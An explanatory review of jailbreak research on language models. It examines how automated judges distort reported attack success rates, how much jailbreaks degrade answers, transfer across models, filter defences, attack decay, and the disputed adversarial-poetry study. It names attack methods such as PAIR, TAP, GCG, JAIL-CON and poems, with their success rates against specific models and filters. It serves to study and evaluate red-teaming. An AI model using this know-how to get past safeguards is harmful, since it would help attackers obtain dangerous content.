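The effect of a judge's mistakes follows from a short formula:

observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

- **a** is the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the definition of success.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts.

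The first product is the share of responses that the judge correctly counts as successes, and the second is the share that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose two ways of rewording dessert requests both work half the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the desserts. When the first rewording fails, the assistant plainly refuses, and the judge accepts only 2% of these refusals. When the other fails, the assistant gives a recipe for soup, and the judge accepts 30% of the soups. The observed rates are

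0.90 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 46%

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 60%

The second rewording seems to lead by 14 points, although both are equally good at producing desserts. More test requests wouldn't help, because the same gap would appear with 50 or 50,000.

False positives also add up over repeated tries. At a 5% false positive rate, 20 independent tries at requests that never work give a reported success rate of

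1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The formula is also useful for checking claims about a judge. *ATTCK-R* reports that its researchers tested their judge on 300 conversations and estimated a false positive rate of about 12% and a false negative rate of about 15%, which makes the TPR 85%. The paper concludes that the success rate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. With these numbers, the formula gives:

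| True success rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 45% | 45% |
| 90% | 78% |

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out when the true rate is around 45%. The observed rate is within 2.5 points of the true rate only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. For a very weak or very strong attack, the error is several times larger than the paper's margin.

Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards:

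a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With *ATTCK-R*'s values, an observed rate of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.12) / 0.73, or about 66%. This correction works for rates that count single responses, and only if the judge makes mistakes as often on the new responses as on the labelled ones. The soup example shows why the judge's error rates can change from one attack to the next.

### Checking the judge against people

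Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured these errors for four judges on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label was treated as correct. The table gives precision, the share of attacks the judge marked as successful that people confirmed, and recall (the TPR). The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
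|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a rubric | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with a rubric | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The human judges put the success rate at 45%. The same responses could therefore have given a paper a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen models rarely labelled a failed attack a success, but they missed most of the successful ones, so a company using them might think its product was safe when nearly half the responses were harmful. Gao also found that harmless framing around a harmful response often changed the language models' verdicts.

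Gao advises researchers to prefer a trained classifier, but the evidence for that is thin. Gao, who works at the company Veyon Solutions and is the paper's only author, tested three small language models without tuning their instructions and left commercial models such as GPT-4o for later work. The test responses came from a set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate their own classifier. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4o-mini with StrongREJECT's rubric did about as well as that classifier.

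Gao also suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This gives 44% for the HarmBench classifier (53% × 0.835), very close to the 45% that people found. The correction doesn't help with Qwen2.5 7B, whose problem as a judge is missed successes.

The correction can also go wrong for the classifier, since precision depends on how often the attack works. Gao's figures imply that the classifier accepts about 16% of failures. If another attack had a true success rate of only 5%, the classifier would report

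0.974 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95 = 20%

Multiplying by 0.835 would lower this to 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Most of the flagged responses would be failed attacks, so the precision from the first set would no longer apply.

Some attack papers include a human check of their own judge. For *RedDarwin* (2026), two people labelled 100 responses and agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of them. The judge counted 47 successes and the people counted 42 and 45. That looks very good, and for the success rate of single responses it is. But the first person's five disagreements must all have been false positives, because the judge counted exactly five more successes. Five mistakes among the 58 failures is a false positive rate of about 9%. Over ten independent tries at requests that never work, a judge with that error rate would report

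1 − (53 / 58)^10 = 59%

The mistakes may well not be independent, and plain refusals are easier to judge than the average failure, so the real effect could be much smaller. However, *RedDarwin*'s attack results count a request as a success if the attack gets through within a set number of queries, and a check of 100 single responses can't show how accurate those results are. To find out, people would have to read the responses that led to requests being counted as successes.

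For *Break Me If You Can* (2026), three language models voted on each response, then people reviewed the responses flagged as successes and confirmed 94.2% of them. This is good evidence that the attack's reported successes are mostly real. But nobody read the rejected responses, so the true success rate could be higher than the reported one. A sample for checking a judge should include some rejected responses, especially if a company will use the judge to decide that its product is safe.

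Researchers sometimes compare two automated judges instead. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B gave highly consistent success rates on responses from two commercial models. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of one judge, but both could still make the same mistakes, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did on some requests.

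### Does a successful answer help the attacker?

Even a judge that agrees perfectly with human labelers may not measure how dangerous a response is. Some responses, such as a threatening letter, can do harm without being correct, but instructions for a weapon have to work, and most labelers can't tell whether they would. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That makes the responses easier to grade, but a response with a perfect score may save an attacker no more than an hour of searching.

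They also suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. A safety-trained model may give a poor response because it is partly refusing, so they ran two experiments in which refusal shouldn't matter. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model that answers such requests even without a jailbreak. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and sent them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals on safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

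The MMLU experiment is the stronger of the two because its answers are right or wrong, so scoring them doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But Souly and colleagues used string matching to measure how well each jailbreak avoided refusals, and string matching was the worst judge in their comparison. A model reduced to nonsense by a jailbreak produces few refusal phrases and few correct answers, which would create some of this pattern by itself. The experiments are better evidence that many jailbreaks damage answers than that getting past a refusal necessarily damages them.

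Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage more directly. They took maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either with a standing instruction or by further training. They also reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs and drug trafficking, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

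tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without refusal training

The accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count against the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. If a jailbreak gets it to answer and 70% of its answers are right, the tax is

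(93.9 − 70) / 93.9 = 25%

PAIR's tax on these problems was 91%, which leaves an accuracy of only about 8%. Other jailbreaks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. A simple instruction that cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce it at all, so the attacks caused the loss, not the refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%, a loss that success rates alone would not show.

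PAIR's 91% is surprising, because Souly and colleagues found that PAIR was one of the few jailbreaks that produced good responses. But the two teams measured different things. Specific and convincing responses score higher on StrongREJECT's rubric, and a wrong solution to a maths problem can be both. Changes to the details of a request also matter more in maths problems. If PAIR changes a few details while rewriting a request for a phishing email, the result may still be useful to the attacker, but changing one number in a maths problem makes the answer wrong. Nikolić and colleagues told PAIR not to change the question itself, which should have made such changes less common but may not have prevented them all.

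It is less clear whether the jailbreak tax protects anyone as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable Claude models from Anthropic lost less. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of harmless biology questions, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible before answering.

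The choice of jailbreaks may explain the disagreement. Of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 disguise the text with a code, and a stronger model is better at decoding it. None of the 28 uses another language model to rewrite the question, as PAIR and TAP do, and those two were among the attacks that degraded answers most in the earlier study. The newer result is good evidence that coded attacks degrade stronger models' answers less, but it doesn't show that PAIR's tax has shrunk. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best one for each jailbreak and question set, as a persistent attacker might. An attacker with only one try could get worse answers.

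The loss also varied by task. Across all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of the accuracy on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, the loss was 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore leave simple facts almost intact but could still make a working plan much worse.

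Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only its models, but their conclusion doesn't flatter the company. They advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the filters that Anthropic now runs alongside its models, which limits the immediate danger. But the strongest jailbreak got past them in at least 92% of tests on 25 harmful biology requests, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by only 2%.

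## Do the results hold for other models, newer models and deployed products?

A jailbreak can work as its paper reports and still fail on the product a red-teamer has to test. The second supermarket's assistant may run on another language model, whose developer trained it to refuse differently. The developer may have updated that model since the paper came out, or the supermarket may have added a filter that blocks suspicious messages before they reach the model. If a company has switched off the version the researchers attacked, nobody can retest it to find out what changed.

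### Thirty attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues tried to match the published success rates of 30 attacks, 28 of which were for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These published rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the attacks work on OpenAI's later models.

The common test fills part of that gap by using the same requests and the same judge on ten models. The 30 published success rates average 84%. In the common test, the attacks' success rates averaged 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI.

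Success rates differed greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including TAP, whose published rate on GPT-4o is 94%. But two versions of JAIL-CON, an attack that disguises the request, succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. The stronger version did about as well on GPT-5.1 as its published rate of 92% on GPT-4o, but it never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

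GPT-OSS-120B looks like the safest of the ten, and half of the attacks failed on it completely. Yet Mousetrap, which hides the request in a multi-step puzzle, succeeded 82% of the time, and RTS-Attack, which presents it as part of a report, 51.1%. These two attacks account for almost half of the model's average. The other 28 average only

(30 × 9.13 − 82 − 51.1) / 28 = 5.0%

The 9.13% average is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the 30 attacks at random, but a real attacker who finds that Mousetrap works will keep using it. The average also depends on which attacks the testers included. Adding ten that always fail would lower it to 6.8% without making the model any safer.

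Averages for types of attack have the same problem. On GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many candidate prompts averaged 50.9%, while those that revise a prompt after each response averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4, the revising attacks did better, averaging 71.5% against 45.0%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the best search strategy depends on the target. But only five of the 30 attacks generate many candidates, and two of those are the versions of JAIL-CON. The other three average about 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below the revising attacks. The unusual success of one paper's attacks may therefore explain the reversal.

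### Moving a prompt to another model

Fang and colleagues ran each method afresh on every model, whereas scanners often reuse stored prompts developed against another model. An attack transfers if its prompts also work on the new model. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, which is sometimes clear from their papers' titles. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG is called *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, while Meade and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

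In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used nine attacks to produce prompts on Vicuna, a small open model, and then sent these prompts to eight other models. Some of the study's 160 requests were harmless. GCG succeeded on 87% of the requests on Vicuna, but its prompts had an average success rate of 35% on the other models, lower than the 40% for unmodified requests.

Transfer still has some value. Many of the unmodified requests were easy, and an odd-looking prompt can make a model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. In the categories for illegal activities, disinformation and privacy breaches, unmodified requests worked only 3% or 4% of the time, while the transferred prompts from all nine attacks averaged between 23% and 27%.

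For five of the attacks, transferred prompts can also be compared with a fresh attack on each of the eight models. The first column of rates is calculated from the single-model results.

| Attack | Fresh attack on each model | Prompts from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| LAA (random search from a fixed template) | 85% | 63% |
| TAP | 64% | 54% |
| PAIR | 63% | 40% |
| DrAttack (splits up and rewords the request) | 60% | 45% |
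| GPTFuzz (mutates handwritten prompts) | 55% | 41% |

The stored prompts lost between 10 and 23 points. PAIR's stored prompts did no better on average than the unmodified requests, although a fresh PAIR search succeeded on well over half of those requests. A scanner that contains only stored prompts could therefore report that PAIR is ineffective against a model that a fresh search breaks quite easily.

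### The same training, run twice

Whether an attack works depends on the model's training data and safety methods, and also on chance during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 25 collections of training text. For each collection, they took three models trained on that text with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

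When two models came from the same original training run and differed only in the order of the safety examples, the best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs. This figure fell to 27% when the models came from separate runs on the same text. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a model from a separate run about a quarter of the time.

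The attacks' effectiveness carried over to other models better than their ranking did. Chang and colleagues found that the top 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate run. A red-teamer can therefore expect a strong attack to remain fairly strong, but shouldn't test only the attack that worked best last year.

These models have at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. Each template's rate was measured on only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of the changes at the top are sampling noise. But the noise affects both kinds of pairs, so it can't easily explain the gap between 67% and 27%. If larger models behave the same way, an update built on the same pretrained model should keep more of the previous version's weaknesses than a model trained from scratch would.

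### Filters around the model

Researchers usually attack a model on its own, while customers use a product that may check messages on the way in and responses on the way out. Chu and colleagues measured 16 attacks on nine models with eight defences, first one at a time and then all together. The defences include a reminder to behave responsibly, classifiers that look for harmful content, and a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable. Another is Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreak prompts. These are the average success rates for seven of the attacks:

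| Attack | No added defence | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM (a handwritten prompt from a website) | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 36% |

LAA was the strongest attack on unprotected models, but it was useless against models protected by Prompt Guard. Chu and colleagues class LAA and AutoDAN as heuristic attacks, which improve an existing prompt through random changes or a genetic search. These attacks start from a few handwritten prompts, so the prompts they produce look alike and a classifier can easily learn to recognise them. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack produce more varied and natural text, so they lost only 6 to 8 points to Prompt Guard.

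Success rates on an unprotected model can therefore be a poor guide to which attacks threaten a product. DrAttack was in the middle of the original ranking but did best against all eight defences. Chu and colleagues recommend giving heuristic attacks lower priority, which makes sense for a product with a good input filter, but someone who runs a downloaded model without filters still has to worry about LAA.

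The zeros also call for caution because LAA and AutoDAN are older than Prompt Guard and weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who notices that a filter blocks every attempt will try something that looks different. Running eight defences at once may also block many ordinary messages, such as requests for soup recipes, which would make a recipe assistant much less useful.

Commercial filters have similar gaps. Anthropic's stopped most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried, but rarely the strongest one.

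### How quickly attacks stop working

Attack researchers know that their results may not last. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), which presents a story-based attack, describes its findings as a snapshot and warns that updates to the target models may make the attack less effective.

Chu and colleagues retested 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from 19 January to 30 August 2024. On 16 February, the name "GPT-3.5" began to point to a new version of the model, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. The handwritten prompts and most of the attacks that disguise a request largely stopped working, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP remained relatively stable. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and only two attacks on it became less successful, both slightly.

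The attacks mostly lost their effect when OpenAI replaced the model, so a paper's age alone is a poor measure of whether its attack still works. The rates on GPT-3.5 also changed slightly after February. Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI made small unannounced updates, but random variation in the responses and the judge's verdicts could also explain the changes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, ran 11 attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and also found that success rates generally fell from older to newer models. Some small models resisted complicated attacks because they couldn't follow the instructions, so their resistance isn't evidence of better safeguards.

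Some of the attacks scored far below their published rates. Age may explain part of the drop, but Huang and colleagues also count a success only if the response completely answers the original harmful question. Several attacks reword the question so heavily that the model answers a different one, and a more lenient judge would have counted those answers as successes. The trend between models is more convincing because the same judge scored all of them. However, the judge was trained on responses from Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, so it may be less accurate on newer models.

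Neither study shows how long an attack normally lasts. Finding out would require running the same attacks, with the same requests and judge, on each new model for several years. The fortnightly series is closest, but it covers two models over seven months and ended in 2024, so it can't show whether half of today's attacks will still work in three months or in two years.

### Old attacks on models from 2026

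The most recent evidence comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested three Anthropic models with attacks published in 2023 and 2024. The study used a list of 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
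| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| PAP (persuasion, one attempt) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

(PAIR's rates come from fewer requests than the others.)

TAP's published rate of 94% on GPT-4o has shrunk to between 5% and 9%. The requests and the attack's settings are different, and the panel of judges is stricter, so better safety training may not explain the whole difference. But the judges can't explain much of it. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4% of the successes that TAP's own scorer had found. If Franco had trusted the scorer, the rate would have been at most

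8.52 / 0.544 = 16%

Newer models weren't always safer. For TAP and PAP combined, the attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Part of this rise may be due to changes in the attacks. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer language model to write the attack prompts, because the earlier one was no longer the strongest available, and a different scorer to guide TAP's search.

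Fable 5's good result with TAP depends heavily on how often it didn't reply. TAP's attempts got a response 56.1% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 91.0% on Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the prompts the models answered, TAP succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. A missing reply protects users as well as a refusal does, but a company using the model in its own product should check that the product behaves the same way.

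### When a safe result is wrong

Published attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, DeepInception and TAP, both from 2023, scored 0% against GPT-5.1, while JAIL-CON, from October 2025, succeeded up to 94% of the time. The model would have seemed immune to a red-teamer who tested it with only the two older attacks.

A scan of Opus 4.8 with fixed templates would be almost as misleading. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts with six kinds of disguise and template, and only 80 succeeded. Even if every success came from a different request, these attacks would have worked on about 1% of the 7,826 requests, compared with 8.52% for TAP.

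A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If the judge is right, one harmful answer proves that the model can give it. If all 50 reworded dessert requests fail, the Wilson interval for that attack's success rate runs from 0% to about 7%, and it doesn't cover other ways of asking.

Attackers can also see which attempts fail, change a paper's method and combine ideas that researchers tested separately. Methods such as PAIR and TAP may improve without a new paper, because anyone can replace the language model that writes the prompts with a better one. *Jailbreak Foundry* kept each attack's default settings in its common test, and the attacks' designers had mostly chosen those settings for older targets, so an attack that scored 0% on GPT-5.1 might still work if someone adapted it to that model.

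A low overall success rate can also hide a serious weakness in one area. PAP rewrites a request once, using ordinary persuasion, and does not adapt to the target's responses. It succeeded on 7.63% of all requests to Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation.

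## Why are overstated claims published, and how are they corrected?

Researchers can overstate how well an attack works without inventing data, by using a lenient judge or allowing a few hundred extra tries. arXiv's moderators don't check for either. The computer scientist Javier Rando thinks the problem starts earlier, when researchers decide to write yet another jailbreak paper.

### The case against another jailbreak paper

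In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Rando compares the field to ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs on which research teams competed for years for higher accuracy. He thinks most jailbreak papers look the same. Researchers take a model they already know is vulnerable to some method, change the method slightly and report an increase of, say, 5%. His most common example is role-play, where people keep inventing new fictional scenarios for the same harmful requests.

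He doesn't object to attacks in general. He sees a jailbreak as a tool for evaluating a security feature, the model's refusals, and credits early papers with showing that refusals fail when someone changes the input. He also values GCG and the first attacks that used a second language model, because they were new ways to attack models at scale. But people who test defences still use the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests the improvements mattered little even to specialists.

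Rando would like the field to behave more like research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for and overwrites other parts of its memory. After a well-known article explained the technique, the later work that mattered was on fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or on defenses against it. Researchers didn't write hundreds of papers that each described another overflow.

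In the copy of his essay on ICLR Blogposts, the conference's site for such essays, he describes the papers he thinks are worth writing. One kind breaks a supposedly robust model or defence, using requests that the developer's own policy forbids. An example would be a systematic way past circuit breakers. Another kind explores a new threat model, such as attacks on agents or on models that accept images. He excludes new encodings and small changes that revive patched attacks, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

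A five-point gain may not be real, since it is smaller than the average gap between published rates and those of the reimplementations in *Jailbreak Foundry*. However, Rando doesn't count the papers he criticizes, so his "most" is a specialist's impression.

Rando also prints replies from colleagues, some of whom pointed out that researchers are bad at judging their own work and tend to think their paper is the exception. He agrees, and suggests asking reviewers and colleagues for their views while a project is still an idea. Others argued that small papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this, but would rather see those people explore more promising problems. When colleagues said that systems were getting harder to break, he replied that most of this progress comes from closed products with many components, and that people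 have still broken every one of these products in some way.

### What small papers are good for

Red-teamers have more reason than academics to want papers on small variations of known attacks. A red-teamer who ran only the older attacks on GPT-5.1 could have missed the weakness exposed by JAIL-CON, a newer way to disguise a request, although by Rando's standard one more disguise is hardly worth a conference paper. The best template often differs even between models trained on the same text, so testing with 50 similar attacks may reveal a weakness that the five most original ones would not.

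Each paper is also an existence proof, because a single harmful response reveals a weakness that the developer will want to know about. This justifies publishing the dessert attack even if most of the responses it counted as successes were harmless, but it doesn't justify the 90% success rate claimed in the abstract.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept part of this. They think an attack on a vaguely defined problem can be valuable if the potential harm is clear and immediate. They want researchers to state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding, and readers to judge the paper by that aim. For work meant to advance scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions.

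### Why exaggeration is hard to prove

They mainly argue that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than the attacks researchers studied before. In the earlier work, an attacker might alter a photo of a cat so that a program labelled it as something else. A typical rule allowed a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel. Anyone could check the size of the change and read the label, so there was little room to dispute whether an attack had worked.

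It isn't always clear what should count as an attack on a language model, because "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker may type anything. For example, a model asked to repeat a harmful text will produce harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness. Gradient-based searches are less effective on text than on images, and Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. If an automated search has little success against a model, that is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe.

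Automated judges can also distort results. An attack that works on the target may also work on the judge, which would then mark a real success as a failure. A defence that uses the same judge as a filter would get a perfect score, because it would block exactly the responses the judge counts as harmful. Unannounced model updates can also prevent critics from repeating the original experiment.

Exaggeration is hard to prove when a result depends on how a team defines a successful jailbreak. A critic can check a claim that a program labelled a cat as a dog, but if a team counts a vague, useless response as a success, the critic can only argue that the definition should have been stricter.

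Clear definitions don't guarantee good research, though. Rando and colleagues say that many evaluations of image defences also lacked rigour, and that even the small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They also argue that it is hard to define what a model must never say, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. This is their answer to the view that jailbreaks are simpler to deal with because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to label every image correctly.

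### Which incentives are on record

Vague definitions can make attacks look stronger or weaker than they are, but the best-known mistakes make them look stronger. The obvious explanation is that researchers benefit from reporting high numbers, though only part of that explanation is documented.

Some teams may report high attack success rates by trying several versions of an attack and publishing the best one, but this is conjecture, because readers see only the versions that the teams kept.

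Researchers have also made unequal comparisons, such as 392 tries against one, but we can't tell why from the papers. They may have wanted a large lead, lacked computing power, or not noticed the imbalance.

The pressure to appear original is harder to document. If conferences accept papers that make small improvements, researchers have a reason to present those improvements as new discoveries. But Rando gives no acceptance figures, and what he describes could also happen if conferences rejected most of these papers and they stayed on arXiv.

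Reporters can cover a "universal" jailbreak more easily than a 2% success rate, and they can cover it from a preprint before any reviewer has read the paper. This press attention is easy to document, but it is usually impossible to tell from a paper whether researchers chose its title or experiments to attract it.

### The poems that readers could not check

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, a November 2025 preprint by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, reported that many models answer harmful requests rewritten as poems. This striking claim received heavy press coverage, and the prompts are secret. The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each setting a short scene and ending with an instruction, and sent each poem once to 25 models. They also had DeepSeek R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from the public benchmark AILuminate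 into verse. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
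| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Average of all 25 | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The average increase from 8.1% to 43.1% is far too large to be chance. Extra tries or a change of judges can't explain it either, because each prompt got only one try and the same judges scored the prose and the verse. The team included a proper baseline, which many attack papers lack. Verse, or something that comes with it, clearly made many models less likely to refuse.

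The paper's title calls the attack universal, and the text describes the effect as uniform across everything tested, but Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with verse than with prose. The abstract's claim of success rates "up to 18 times higher" seems to rest on Qwen3 Max alone, which had a very low baseline. The average increase was about fivefold, and the introduction gives the maximum as three times.

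Bisconti and colleagues also state that smaller models consistently refuse more often than larger ones from the same company. This holds for the GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's two downloadable models show the opposite. The 20-billion-parameter model complied with 65% of the handwritten poems, compared with 50% for the 120-billion-parameter model.

The 62% is weaker evidence than the 43%. GPT-5's 10% is two successes in only 20 poems, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 30%. The tables give no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so they don't show how much the verse added. One caption also calls the poems the "Top 20", which may mean the researchers picked the most successful ones from a longer list. If so, new poems by the same writers would probably do worse.

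Bisconti and colleagues' comparison with older jailbreaks is also shaky. MLCommons, the industry group that developed AILuminate, had measured an increase from 20% to 40% with its own set of jailbreaks. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't directly comparable, since the judges differ. But they then argue that their fivefold increase shows a much larger effect than MLCommons' twofold one, even though the final rates are almost the same (43% and 40%).

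It is also unclear how many of the successes would help a criminal. The paper counts a response as unsafe if it gives useful instructions, but also if it shows "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request. The Scots Gaelic responses could have met that second condition. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the judges' verdicts people checked. The introduction gives 5% of all outputs, or about 3,000, and the methods section gives 600.

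Readers can't settle these questions by reading the poems, because the paper prints only a harmless stand-in about a baker's oven. It ends by asking how to make a layer cake, so it would work as a test only for the invented supermarket. The researchers told WIRED (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025) that the real poems were too dangerous to share and that the method was "probably easier than one might think".

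If effective poems are that easy to write, secrecy hinders critics more than attackers. An attacker needs only one new poem that works, but if the models refuse a critic's new poems, the original team can reply that its own were better. Still, the worry about safety is reasonable, since eight of the 20 poems concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and publishing a prompt that works would save attackers some effort. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the team should release its data.

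The team could have compromised by publishing the verse versions of milder requests, such as those about copyright, and giving the weapons poems only to researchers who agreed to keep them private. It could also have listed the verdict for each request without printing the response. According to WIRED, the researchers contacted the companies to share their results. That helps the companies fix their models, but readers still can't check the numbers, and any fix makes a later test harder to compare with the original.

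### What the press made of the poems

WIRED's article opens by claiming that a poem can get ChatGPT to help build a nuclear bomb, which the paper doesn't show. The paper's two poems about uranium centrifuges succeeded on 56% and 40% of the 25 models, but GPT-5 complied with only two of the 20 poems, and the tables don't show which two. WIRED also reports that the method worked on all the models to some degree. But GPT-5 Nano refused every handwritten poem, and on the longer list, successful attacks on it rose only from about 10 in 1,200 to about 18. The article does note that the researchers can't explain the effect.

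DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) is more careful, reporting that safety mechanisms "sometimes" fail. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the study in *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025). Its summary, written by a language model, gives the 62% figure and names ChatGPT and Gemini, but doesn't mention how much results differed between models. In December, the preprint *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) noted that the poetry paper had not passed peer review, but cited The Guardian for that paper's claim that the attack is universal.

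Some critics suspected that the paper was marketing. A reader's comment under Schneier's post summarises the view of the writer David Gerard, who called it an advert "shaped a bit like a paper". Seven of the ten authors list an affiliation with DEXAI, which the comment describes as a company that sells help with ethical AI and WIRED describes as a think tank. The affiliation gives readers a reason to check the claims carefully, but critics are guessing when they say the authors wrote the paper to win customers.

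### A later test by the same lab

The most informative follow-up comes from the same lab, so it isn't independent. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) ran the AILuminate requests on another model, Qwen3 14B. The success rate was 10.4% in prose and 46.9% in verse, close to the earlier averages. They used the same three judges, but this time people checked all the outputs. The paper also includes an example poem about a cyberattack, so the lab no longer kept every prompt secret.

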